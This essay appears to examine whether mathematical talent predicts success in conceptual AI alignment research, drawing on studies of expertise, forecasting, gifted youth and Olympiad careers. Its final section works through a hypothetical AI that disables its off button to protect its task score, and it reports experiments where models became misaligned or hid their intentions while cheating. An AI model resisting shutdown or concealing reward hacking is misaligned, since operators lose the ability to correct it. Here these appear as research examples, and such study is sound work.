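Following Voss, Schraagen compared several kinds of expert. His participants had to plan a study for the maker of Coca-Cola, which had received complaints that the drink no longer tasted as good as before. The company wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink it, compared with Pepsi and a house brand. Schraagen kept the task vague on purpose, particularly about whether a study of taste would explain the complaints.

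The participants included specialists in the psychology of the senses, whose field covers taste, and experimenters with at least ten years' experience in other areas. These are the group averages:

| Group | People | Minutes spent | Solutions | Remarks about the problem before working out a method | Times they mentally ran the experiment and stopped to apply a design rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
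| Undergraduates | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Graduate students | 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Experimenters from other areas | 3 | 13 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Specialists | 4 | 14 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

Both groups of experts tended to make sense of the problem first, then choose a general method, fill in the details and check for errors, stepping back when necessary. The undergraduates moved between these steps in a way that Schraagen could not distinguish from chance.

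The last column shows how the experimenters from other areas handled gaps in their knowledge. One imagined handing a participant a drink and realised that something might have to come before the next one, such as a bite of bread, a pause or a neutral drink. This experimenter knew that an earlier taste can distort a later one, but lacked the expertise to choose a remedy. The specialists rarely needed to imagine an experiment in this way because they already had standard methods.

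Another of these experimenters had recently studied how people perceive highways, and proposed placing the colas in a "perceptual space" of soft drinks. Schraagen thinks the idea probably came from the highway research. If so, this expert noticed an analogy without a hint, which most people failed to do with the fortress and the tumour. Many undergraduates thought instead of a television advertisement, the "Pepsi challenge", which asks people which cola they prefer, not what they taste.

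In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen (1993) concludes that experts on an unfamiliar problem keep the form of their reasoning but lose some of the content. Their solutions were considerably worse than the specialists'. According to Schunn and Anderson, the plans were perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. The judges were also specialists and may have favoured methods they knew, although being unlikely to work is a real fault in a plan.

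The graduate students had designed only three or four experiments each, yet they ran through their plans about as often as the experienced researchers from other areas. In a later study, *Representatie van onderzoeksparadigma's als functie van bekendheid met onderzoek* (1992), Schraagen found no differences between people with three years of experience and people with thirty. These habits seem to develop early in a research career. If the same is true of mathematics, a famous mathematician may bring no more of these habits to a new field than someone who has just finished a doctorate.

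### Testing two theories of memory

Schraagen's participants never saw the results of their experiments. Schunn and Anderson wanted to see what experts do with results, so they built a simulated psychology laboratory. The problem was the spacing effect, which is that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. Participants had to find out whether either of two theories explained it:

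- **Shifting context.** A person's surroundings and mood change over time. Spread-out sessions link the material to more varied circumstances, so one of them is more likely to resemble the circumstances of the test.
- **Frequency regularity.** The mind estimates how long it will need a memory from how far apart the sessions are, and forgets more slowly after longer gaps.

In each experiment, participants set all six variables but could vary at most four, holding the rest constant. They predicted the outcome, saw the simulated results and then designed another experiment. They had 40 minutes. Four of the ten professors studied memory, and the other six were social and developmental psychologists. The researchers divided the undergraduates into two groups by SAT mathematics score, with averages of 728 and 586.

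| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students, higher maths scores | Students, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke simple rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Correctly described the effects of the variables they had tested | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

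The simple rules included making the difference being tested large enough to have a visible effect. The psychologists from outside memory research followed these rules as reliably as the memory researchers did and also kept their experiments simple, usually varying no more than two things at once. About half the students tried to vary more than four.

But the outsiders did not know which variables were likely to matter. Memory researchers know that results often depend on the kind of test, such as whether people have to recall a word freely or complete its first letters, so they varied the kind of test more often. They also always chose study gaps in the same range as the delay before the test, where the frequency theory makes its most telling predictions. The outsiders often did not. All four memory researchers discovered that the simulation contradicted the theory of shifting context, but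 far fewer of the others did. People with good experimental habits often failed to reach the right conclusion in 40 minutes.

Schunn and Anderson conclude that scientific expertise includes general skills beyond reasoning ability, because the two groups of students did about equally well on these skills overall. The table shows one exception, which is that only 6 percent of the students with lower mathematics scores mentioned the theories they were supposed to be testing, compared with 64 percent of those with higher scores. Mathematical ability, or something related to it, was therefore associated with better performance on arguably the most important habit, keeping the purpose of the work in mind.

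The professors also differed from the students in much more than training. Universities select professors for research ability, and the study had no equally able professors from other fields, such as law or history. The expert groups' fields were also fairly close, since all the experts were psychologists. Schunn and Anderson point out that memory researchers and social psychologists ask different questions and attend different conferences. But both learn to run experiments on people, while a number theorist may never have run an experiment of any kind.

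### Historians outside their period

Wineburg asked two historians to read seven 19th-century documents and work out what they revealed about Abraham Lincoln's views on race. The documents included speeches by Lincoln and his rival Stephen Douglas, two racist defences of slavery and a statement by an opponent of slavery. One historian had spent his career on Lincoln and the American Civil War, while the other specialised in a different part of American history.

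| | Lincoln specialist | Other historian |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 165 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Time taken to identify the main issues | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Times he said he was confused or lacked knowledge | 7 | 21 |
| Times he referred back to an earlier document | 3 | 20 |

The non-specialist historian soon became confused. When he read Douglas's accusation that Lincoln believed God had made the races equal, he admitted that he didn't know whether Lincoln believed it. As he read, he kept track of what he would need to know before he could judge. Then he came to a claim that God had intended Africans to be slaves, and went back through the earlier documents to see how Lincoln had connected God with slavery. He concluded that Lincoln based his case on the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence and had mentioned God only as showing mercy to people in terrible conditions.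 Wineburg judged that this understanding was close to the one the specialist had started with.

In an earlier study, Wineburg and a colleague had given the same documents to 14 college students training to be teachers. Some took Lincoln's words at face value, while others explained his contradictions by comparing him to a modern politician with speechwriters and press conferences. The non-specialist historian knew such comparisons are risky and held back from the first interpretation that occurred to him.

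By the end, the non-specialist still lacked some of the specialist's knowledge. Lincoln had described some people as "capable of thinking as white men", which baffled the non-specialist. The specialist thought Lincoln meant free men, since Lincoln had never seen white people enslaved, and suggested checking whether opponents of slavery had used the phrase in the same way.

With only two historians, the difference between them could be one of personality. Wineburg wanted the specialist to read documents from the other man's period as well, but neither had time. Leinhardt and Young (1996), in *Two Texts, Three Readers*, came closer to that design. Two historians each read a document central to their own work and one chosen by the other, and a third historian read both. Leinhardt and Young found that historians have general ways of identifying and interpreting a document, such as asking who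 wrote it and comparing it with others, which they can use outside their specialty.

Wineburg mentions a similar case from mathematics. The researcher Alan Schoenfeld gave a geometry problem to a number theorist who had not studied geometry for years. The mathematician said at first that he didn't know where to start, but he worked his way to a solution. College students who knew more about the topic failed. This suggests that persistence can help experts with unfamiliar problems, but the problem was well-defined and still in mathematics.

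Across these studies, people kept their ways of organising the work, such as dividing it into parts, checking a plan against its purpose and noticing what they did not know. They lost the judgements that depend on the subject, such as which variable will matter or what a phrase meant at the time. The chemists show that even the habits don't always transfer. People learn the habits that their own field's problems require, and these differ between fields. In *Cross-Field Differences in Creative Problem-Solving Skills*, Mumford, Antes and colleagues (2010) scored 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences on skills such as defining a problem and generating ideas, and found that the three groups had different strengths. Mathematicians often have to find the right definition before they can prove anything, so they may be better prepared for conceptual work than the chemists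 were for politics, though none of these studies tested that.

### Governing a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner made vague problems easier to score by simulating them on a computer. In his best-known study, each participant governed an imaginary town, Lohhausen, for ten simulated years, with the vague goal of making it prosper. The town's factory, housing, taxes and population affected one another, often after a delay, and nobody told the participants how. Many dealt with one complaint at a time and caused new problems elsewhere.

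Early work with Lohhausen found that intelligence tests did not predict who governed well. If that were generally true, ability at well-defined problems would tell us little about ability at complex ones. But a single simulated town is a poor measuring instrument. One unlucky decision in the first year can affect the next nine, so the same person might do much better on a second attempt. Such noise hides a correlation in a predictable way:

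observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the simulation)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfectly repeatable score. As a hypothetical example, if the true correlation is 0.6 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation would be about 0.28 when the simulation's reliability is 0.25, and about 0.51 when it is 0.8.

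A 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between intelligence and performance on complex simulated systems. The correlation was stronger in tests that use several small systems instead of one large one, as we would expect from the formula. But small systems are also more like ordinary test questions, which could produce the same pattern.

General mental ability helps with problems whose workings are hidden, but it leaves much of the variation between people unexplained. A simulated town is also easier than a real research problem in one respect, because players soon see the effect of each decision, such as raising taxes.

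### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, and Kahneman had studied the errors of confident people. In a 2009 paper, they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have practiced for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

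We can apply the same conditions to the activities that matter here:

| Activity | How regular is it? | When do people find out that they were wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Very, because the rules never change | Within a few moves, or by the end of the game |
| Mathematical proof | Very | In minutes if a counterexample turns up, or in months if a reviewer finds a gap |
| Political forecasting | Weakly | After months or years, and luck makes the lesson unclear |
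| Long-range research | Often unknown | After many years, or never |

Mathematicians get good feedback about whether an argument works, but much slower feedback about whether a question was worth asking. Kahneman and Klein stressed that a professional may have real skill at some parts of a job and confidence without skill at others. By that reasoning, we should trust a mathematician's feeling that a proof has a gap much more than their feeling that a new definition captures what matters about an AI system.

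Long delays also make it hard to learn from experience. If a researcher correctly picks the more promising of two approaches 60 percent of the time, it would take about 150 judgements with clear outcomes to distinguish them reliably from someone who guesses. A chess player can play that many games in a few months, but few researchers learn the outcomes of that many long-range judgements in a whole career.

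The conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgement. A person without trustworthy intuitions can still reason slowly, write down assumptions and look for mistakes. Mathematicians are good at that, but alignment researchers disagree about whether it is enough without quick feedback.

### Good judgement about the future

Political forecasting is a good test of judgement under slow feedback, because the outcomes eventually become known. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. The experts did better than undergraduates given brief information, but worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own area than experts from other areas.

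The specialists on the Soviet Union in Voss's study gave longer arguments than everyone else, but Tetlock's results suggest that longer arguments need not lead to better predictions. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 33 percent chance of being sound.

Tetlock found that experts' style of thinking mattered more to the accuracy of their forecasts than their profession or political views. He called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained most events by one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty, apparently because they used their knowledge to defend the big idea. Deriving a great deal from a few principles is a strength in mathematics but could encourage the same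 mistake elsewhere, though Tetlock did not study mathematicians.

From 2011, a US intelligence research agency funded forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers predicted world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. The organisers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Someone who gives 80 percent to ten events, eight of which happen, averages 0.16.

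The best forecasters in one year were generally still among the best in the next, on new questions about many countries and subjects. Luck would not have lasted like that, so good forecasting is a skill, and a fairly general one. More accurate forecasters tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more willing to consider evidence against their own views. They also worked harder, and frequent updating was one of the best predictors of accuracy. Most volunteers were well educated, so the narrow range of ability among them may have made reasoning ability look less important than it is.

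The researchers also randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams. Both groups became more accurate. In forecasting, then, ability predicts success and teaching also improves it, although the course taught the same skill that the tournament measured.

A good forecasting record may be useful evidence, alongside a mathematical one, when hiring alignment researchers, because it shows how a person handles uncertainty outside a formal system. But most tournament questions had answers within about a year. The organisers also wrote the questions and specified in advance what would count as a yes, whereas conceptual researchers have to do both themselves.

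## Long-term studies of the mathematically gifted

Studies of successful experts leave out equally able people who quit the same career or chose another. A better way to find out how well mathematical ability predicts later achievement is to test people when they are young and follow all of them, whatever they become.

### A college entrance test at age 12

The best-known project of this kind is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes its method. Children who had scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT at about 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual. Most such children score near the maximum on school tests, which therefore can't rank them, but their SAT scores spread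 out as widely as those of high-school students. Few had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way to answers that older students could get by remembering their lessons.

The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT each have a maximum score of 800. Children could enter the study by doing well enough on either part:

| Group | People | Years tested | Minimum score (maths or verbal) | Approximate rarity | Doctorates by age 33 |
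|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 390 or 370 | 1 in 100 | About 25% |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | 500 or 430 | 1 in 200 | Over 30% |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | 700 or 630 | 1 in 10,000 | Over 50% |

The doctorates include medical and law degrees, and the last figure covers only those who scored at least 700 in mathematics. Between 1 and 2 percent of Americans have a doctorate in this broad sense. The study also follows 1,130 pupils from the 1990s and 714 people who were graduate students in leading American science, mathematics and engineering departments in 1992. The researchers plan to survey participants up to age 65.

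*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) surveyed 1,650 members of the two oldest groups when they were about 50. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 journal articles and obtained 681 patents, but only 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. People who score in the top 1 percent are much more likely than most to have an outstanding research career, but it is still unlikely.

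### Differences within the top 1 percent

IQs in the top 1 percent run from about 137 to beyond 200, more than a third of the whole range, so people in this group can differ widely in ability. Yet many people believe that ability stops mattering above a certain level. In a 2005 letter to *Science*, 79 university administrators and scientists claimed that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers. This would be plausible if everyone in the top 1 percent were much alike.

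Doctorates in the table become more common as ability rises, but the three groups also grew up at different times. Lubinski and Benbow therefore describe an analysis within the two oldest groups that compared the top quarter in mathematics (average score 620) with the bottom quarter (average score 455). About 20 years after the test, people in the top quarter were more likely to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income, or tenure at one of the 50 leading American universities.

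The SAT provides some evidence that high scores do not lead to success only by getting people into better universities. By high school, people in both quarters scored close to the maximum, so colleges could not easily have told them apart by their scores. Opportunity is harder to rule out. The project offered its participants special courses, and the most able children may have received more encouragement from parents and teachers. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reports that participants who had more opportunities to study science and mathematics before college later earned more doctorates and patents, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability.

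The graduate students are a demanding comparison group, because top departments had already selected them for research in their field. By their mid-30s, members of the 1-in-10,000 group had obtained tenure-track posts at leading universities at about the same rate as the graduate students, although the researchers had chosen them by a single test at age 12. Patents were more common among the graduate students, 26.6 percent of whom had at least one, compared with 19.0 percent of the people who had qualified for the 1-in-10,000 group in mathematics. About 1 percent of American adults have a patent.

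In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) looked up 320 members of the 1-in-10,000 group when they were about 38. According to a summary by Makel and colleagues (2016), 15 percent had patents and 7.5 percent had tenure at research-intensive universities. The tenure figure is nearly twice that of the two oldest groups, who were more than ten years older at their last survey. The comparison is rough, because the academic job market changed in between and the two lists of universities may differ. Vanderbilt University (2014) counted 11.3 percent with tenure at an accredited institution of any kind.

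Wai and Brown also reviewed the wider literature on whether there is a threshold above which ability no longer helps people do creative work, and found little consistent support for one. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and researchers did not agree on where it was. The long-term studies are good evidence that differences in mathematical ability still matter at very high levels, at least for careers in science and technology.

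### The balance of mathematical and verbal ability

A total score helps to predict how much someone will achieve, but not in which field. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, calculated two numbers for each of 2,409 participants:

ability level = maths score + verbal score

ability tilt = maths score − verbal score

They then checked what each person had achieved at least 25 years after the test. Park (2007), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the average SAT scores at age 12 or 13 of the people who reached each outcome. "Science" here means mathematics, computer science, engineering and the physical sciences:

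| Later outcome | Average maths score | Average verbal score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in science | 642 | 499 |
| Doctorate in the humanities | 553 | 572 |
| Patent | 626 | 471 |
| Literary publication, such as a novel or play | 561 | 567 |
| Science post at a top-50 university | 697 | 534 |
| Humanities post at a top-50 university | 591 | 557 |

The science and humanities groups did not differ reliably in ability level but differed a great deal in tilt. Among people with university posts, the difference in tilt was 1.62 standard deviations. If tilt follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen scientist would lean further towards mathematics than a randomly chosen humanities scholar about 87 percent of the time. Among people with doctorates, the difference was 0.63 standard deviations, which corresponds to 67 percent. The figures for university posts are less certain because only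 about 20 participants held posts in the humanities.

Kell and colleagues found the same division in the 1-in-10,000 group. People with careers in science had mostly scored higher in mathematics, and those in the humanities had mostly scored higher on the verbal part. Lawyers fell in between. So did many people with advanced degrees in biology and the social sciences, although they were closer to the humanities.

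Nobody seems to have tested which of these profiles predicts success in conceptual research. When alignment researchers state a definition exactly or prove something from it, the work resembles mathematics. Much of the rest is argument in prose about what a definition leaves out, which is closer to philosophy. In the American records described earlier, verbal scores rather than mathematical ones predicted who would choose philosophy. Law may be the nearest comparison in these data, since lawyers must apply exact wording to cases its drafters did not foresee. If so, conceptual research would suit people with both strong verbal and strong mathematical ability better than people with an extreme mathematical tilt.

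That guess does not count against most leading mathematicians. The scientists at top-50 universities averaged 534 on the verbal test at age 12 or 13, not far below the humanities scholars' 557. But it does suggest that a recruiter choosing between two equally good mathematicians should look at how well each writes and argues.

Interests matter as well. Lubinski and Benbow use a theory from career counselling that people stay in a job only if they can do it well and find it rewarding. Women and men in the study earned doctorates at similar rates, but more of the women earned them in the humanities, biology and the social sciences, and both sexes were generally satisfied with their choices. A mathematician who enjoys the certainty of a proof may be able to do conceptual work but dislike it enough to leave.

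### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an even more selective test. Each country sends up to six high-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. For *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 participants from 1981 to 2000, including those who won nothing, and looked up their later doctorates and publications in mathematics.

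About 22 percent had earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each additional point went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics doctorate;
- 2.6 percent more mathematical publications;
- 4.3 percent more citations of those publications.

Points on the two hardest problems in each contest predicted more than points on the other four. Olympiad medallists with mathematics doctorates also published more than others with the same degree, including graduates of the ten leading departments. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as graduates of those departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That multiple is imprecise because at most about a dozen contestants won one.

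The results show that strong performance on well-defined problems can predict success at less defined work, but only within mathematics. This link isn't obvious, because the Olympiad differs from research. Agarwal and Gaule point out that every contest problem has a known solution, and that contestants have only a few hours and can't consult books or colleagues. Research mathematicians also have to decide what to work on and form conjectures.

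Winning a medal might itself advance a career, by giving students confidence or helping them get into a good university. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who scored just high enough for a medal, or for a better medal, with those who just missed it. They found no clear effect on later careers, but the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 6 in the chance of earning a mathematics doctorate.

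Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer mathematical publications than equally high-scoring contestants from rich countries. A recruiter who looks only at published work would therefore overlook some of the most able people.

All the measures of achievement in the study come from mathematics, so a medallist who became an outstanding biologist would count as having published nothing unless some of the work appeared in a mathematical journal. For other careers, the study reports which field people entered but not how well they did there. Of the 2,272 medallists, 24 percent worked in university mathematics, 12.5 percent in other academic fields and about 18 percent in industry. The rest had no online profile. Medallists who scored ten points higher were 7 percentage points more likely to work in university mathematics, but only 2 percentage points more likely to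 work in other academic fields and almost no more or less likely to work in industry.

The Olympiad results therefore support hiring medallists to do mathematics, including any mathematics an alignment team needs. For conceptual work, a recruiter also has to know how closely skill in that work is related to mathematical ability.

### How far one exceptional ability predicts another

Suppose that skill in mathematics and skill in conceptual research both follow bell curves in the population, and that the correlation between them is *r*. We can measure each skill in standard deviations from the average. For a person with mathematical skill *x*, the expected level of the second skill is

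*r* × *x*

and people with that same mathematical skill vary around the expected level with a standard deviation of

√(1 − *r*²)

Someone 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics is about 1 in 32,000. If *r* is 0.5, their expected level in the second skill is 0.5 × 4 = 2 standard deviations above average, and the standard deviation around that level is √0.75, or about 0.87. To be 3 standard deviations above average in the second skill, they must exceed the expected level by 1, which is 1 ÷ 0.87 = 1.15 of those smaller standard deviations. The chance of that is about 12 percent, compared with 0.135 percent for the whole population, so the mathematician is roughly 90 times as likely as a random person to reach this level.

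If *r* is 0.3, the expected level of the second skill is only +1.2, and the chance of reaching +3 falls to about 3 percent, which is still more than 20 times the rate in the population. At either correlation, the mathematician is expected to be much less exceptional in the second skill than in mathematics, and will most likely fall short of +3.

The true correlation is unknown because nobody has a good measure of skill in conceptual research. Wai and Brown cite average correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 between different narrow mental abilities. Tests of mental ability correlate with tests of creativity at about 0.25, or about 0.40 after allowing for measurement error, and with people's own reports of their creative achievements in science at 0.19. An estimate of 0.5 would be reasonable if conceptual research were mostly reasoning, but 0.3 may be closer if it depends heavily on originality.

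The correlation may also be lower among the most able people. In the 1920s, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that different mental abilities were less closely related among able people than among less able ones. Many later researchers have found the same pattern, although they disagree about its size and how much of it comes from tests that are too easy for able people. If Spearman was right, a correlation measured in the general population would lead us to overestimate how well mathematical brilliance predicts other abilities.

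Of the 320 people in the 1-in-10,000 group, 94 percent scored in the top 1 percent even on the weaker of their two SAT parts. With a correlation of 0.5 between the parts, only about a third would be expected to do so. However, both parts require careful reading in English, and the children took them together, having already done well on a school test. Exceptional mathematicians can generally be expected to do very well on verbal reasoning tests, but that is a different skill from judging which of several vague questions deserves a year's work.

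Now suppose that an organisation wants people who are at least 3 standard deviations above average in the second skill. In a population of 100 million, there are about 135,000 of them. If the organisation can't test this skill and has to use mathematics instead, it gets the following results, assuming a correlation of 0.5:

| Required level in mathematics | People who pass | Share of them strong in the second skill | Strong people found | Share of the 135,000 found |
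|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.3 million | 2% | 46,000 | 34% |
| +3 | 135,000 | 6% | 8,200 | 6% |
| +4 | 3,200 | 15% | 490 | 0.4% |

The share in the last row is 15 percent rather than 12 because some people who pass are well above +4. A stricter requirement produces a better group of candidates but excludes more of the people the organisation is looking for. A requirement of +4 excludes more than 99 percent of them. If the correlation is 0.3, the strictest requirement finds only about 110 people.

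This may matter even to a team that wants to hire only ten people and has 490 suitable ones to find, because most of the 490 will have other plans and the team still has to pick them out from the 2,700 or so others who passed. It makes more sense to treat mathematics as one reason to consider a candidate than as a requirement.

Selection by the wrong ability has excluded exceptional people before. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman used a largely verbal intelligence test to choose gifted children for a long-term study. Lubinski and Benbow report that he tested and rejected two boys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later won Nobel Prizes. They believe a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both.

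### Why mathematics may seem not to matter within a strong group

Professors of engineering and physics often say that applicants' SAT scores in mathematics mean little. Park explains that nearly all their applicants score above 700, so the scores barely differ and can't predict much. This is an example of range restriction, and its effect on a correlation is easy to calculate:

restricted correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

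Here *r* is the correlation in the whole population, and *u* is the spread of mathematical ability within the selected group divided by its spread in the population. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a programme admits only the top 1 percent in mathematics, which makes *u* about 0.3. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.25 + 0.0225), or about 0.88, so the correlation within the programme is about 0.17.

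Mathematical ability remains just as useful to the people in the programme. On average they would be 1.3 standard deviations above the population in the second skill. But they differ so little in mathematics that who does best depends largely on other traits, such as persistence or judgement.

An alignment fellowship that selects strong mathematicians could easily misread its own results. If mathematical ability and research success had a correlation of 0.17 among its fellows, it would need records of about 270 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the relationship. For a correlation of 0.5, about 30 would be enough. After a few years with 20 fellows each, the organisers might conclude that mathematics doesn't matter and stop asking for it, and the next fellows could be weaker as a result.

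Selection can even make the relationship look negative. Suppose a fellowship admits people who are outstanding at either mathematics or philosophical argument. Applicants with modest mathematical ability get in only if they argue very well, while outstanding mathematicians get in however well they argue. Among the fellows, the better mathematicians will tend to be worse at philosophical argument, even if the two abilities are positively correlated among the applicants.

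Researchers also disagree about how to correct for range restriction in studies of hiring in general. In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed decades of research and ranked general mental ability among the best predictors of performance across many kinds of job, especially complex ones. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, so researchers usually adjust the observed correlations upwards. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much, and their own estimate for general mental ability was considerably lower. It still predicted performance, but no longer stood out from other predictors such as structured interviews.

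Even the lower estimate supports the view that an able person has an advantage in many unrelated jobs without any transfer of skill. But this research usually measures performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors generally know what good work in their field looks like. Experienced alignment researchers often disagree about whether a piece of conceptual work is good. Their ratings would be less reliable, so mathematical ability would appear to predict success less well than it really does.

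## Researchers' arguments about what alignment work demands

How well mathematical ability predicts success in conceptual alignment research depends on what that research requires, and the people who do it disagree about what it requires. They argue mostly from examples and their own experience rather than from measurements.

### Two problems that are hard to state

Some alignment researchers study how a program should reason about its own choices. For example, a program might have to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note by calculating what it would get in each case and picking the better one. Its code determines in advance which note it will take, so if it takes the $10, the statement "the program takes the $5" is false in the same way as 7 × 8 = 54. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5" is true,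 but so is "if the program takes the $5, it gets a million dollars".

This can lead to absurd decisions. The program might prove that it gets nothing if it takes the $10, and so take the $5. The proof can be correct, because the statement is true if the program never takes the $10.

The program needs a rule for reasoning from an impossible supposition, but it's unclear what the right rule is. If 7 × 8 were 54, 7 × 16 might be twice that, 108, or it might still be 112. We can't check, because there is no world where 7 × 8 is 54. Any rule should conclude that taking the $5 brings $5, but it's less clear whether a program considering that choice should assume that a second computer running the same program also takes the $5. Researchers have to decide what a rule should do before they can prove that any rule does it.

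These questions arise because an AI system is part of the world it reasons about and may be able to inspect its own code. A mathematician who writes as alkjash describes reasoning about such minds as philosophically and technically hard.

A second example is stating what it means for a system to accept correction, a property that alignment researchers call corrigibility. Suppose that a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if its operators shut it down, and that there is a 20 percent chance that they will press the off button. If the system leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it can disable the button at a cost of 1 point, it gets 9, so it disables the button. The obvious remedy is to award points for being shut down, but the right number is hard to find:

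| Points for being shut down | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Disables the button |
| 10 | Leaves the button alone, but won't spend even 0.1 points to repair it if it breaks |
| 11 | Tries to get the operators to press the button, if it can do so cheaply |

Even a perfect solution for the shutdown button would cover only part of what people mean by accepting correction. Operators would also want the system to report its mistakes and to put a working button in any new system it builds. The definition would also have to say whether the system should obey a thief who has stolen the controls. Each case like this adds a requirement, and no experiment can show that the list is complete.

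Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks building an AI that accepts correction, a property called corrigibility, looks unworkable. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that avoiding correction is useful for almost any goal, so a generally intelligent system would tend to rediscover it. He compares the task to teaching a system arithmetic and then getting it to make an exception and say that 222 + 222 = 555. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility is not much evidence against it, because so few people have worked on the problem. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight researchers at Google's AI laboratory mostly agreed that accepting correction conflicts with choosing actions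 purely by their results, but they expected that the difficulties could be overcome, especially if developers can avoid building systems that reason purely in that way.

### What researchers can check

Much of alignment research has a clearer test of success. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge the results:

| Kind of work | How people judge it | An example |
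|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a score improved | Raising an AI system's score on a standard test |
| Normal science, including mathematics | They compare a hypothesis with data, or check a proof | Training a model to write insecure code and measuring whether it misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a definition of corrigibility leaves something out |

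Researchers ran the experiment with insecure code, and the models did become misaligned. In another of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained a model not to write down bad intentions while it reasoned. The model stopped writing them down but kept cheating at its tasks. Other researchers can repeat experiments like these, and can test rival explanations within days.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the methods available for judging it, not by the skills it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A mathematician may therefore have the skills for conceptual research but have only used them where other people could check the results.

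Which questions researchers can test, rather than only argue about, changes over time. They once discussed only in theory whether an AI system might behave well in training to mislead its developers, but they can now test parts of that question on real models. A single project can also involve both testing and argument. An experiment can show whether a system disables its off button under given conditions, but people still have to argue about whether leaving the button alone is enough.

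According to Carlsmith, some people in the field think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it's irrelevant. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, will take a good deal of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can get by without major conceptual advances until they have built AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans. If he is right, the field needs rare conceptual talent less than Yudkowsky thinks, and needs good experimenters more.

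### Yudkowsky's case against hiring geniuses

People who worry about AI risk have repeatedly suggested paying outstanding mathematicians to work on alignment. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment*, a forum post, proposes offering people such as the Fields medallist Terence Tao about $5 million for a year's work. In item 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against expecting such offers to produce great alignment work. He gives three reasons, which we can compare with the evidence from earlier sections.

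Proven geniuses come from fields where people quickly find out which results are good, and they might not do equally great work without that feedback. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition support this, at least for quick judgements about which ideas are promising. But Olympiad scores predict success in research mathematics, where feedback is slower than in a contest and nobody supplies the questions. Mathematicians can therefore cope with some loss of feedback, although a research proof is still far easier to check than a definition of corrigibility.

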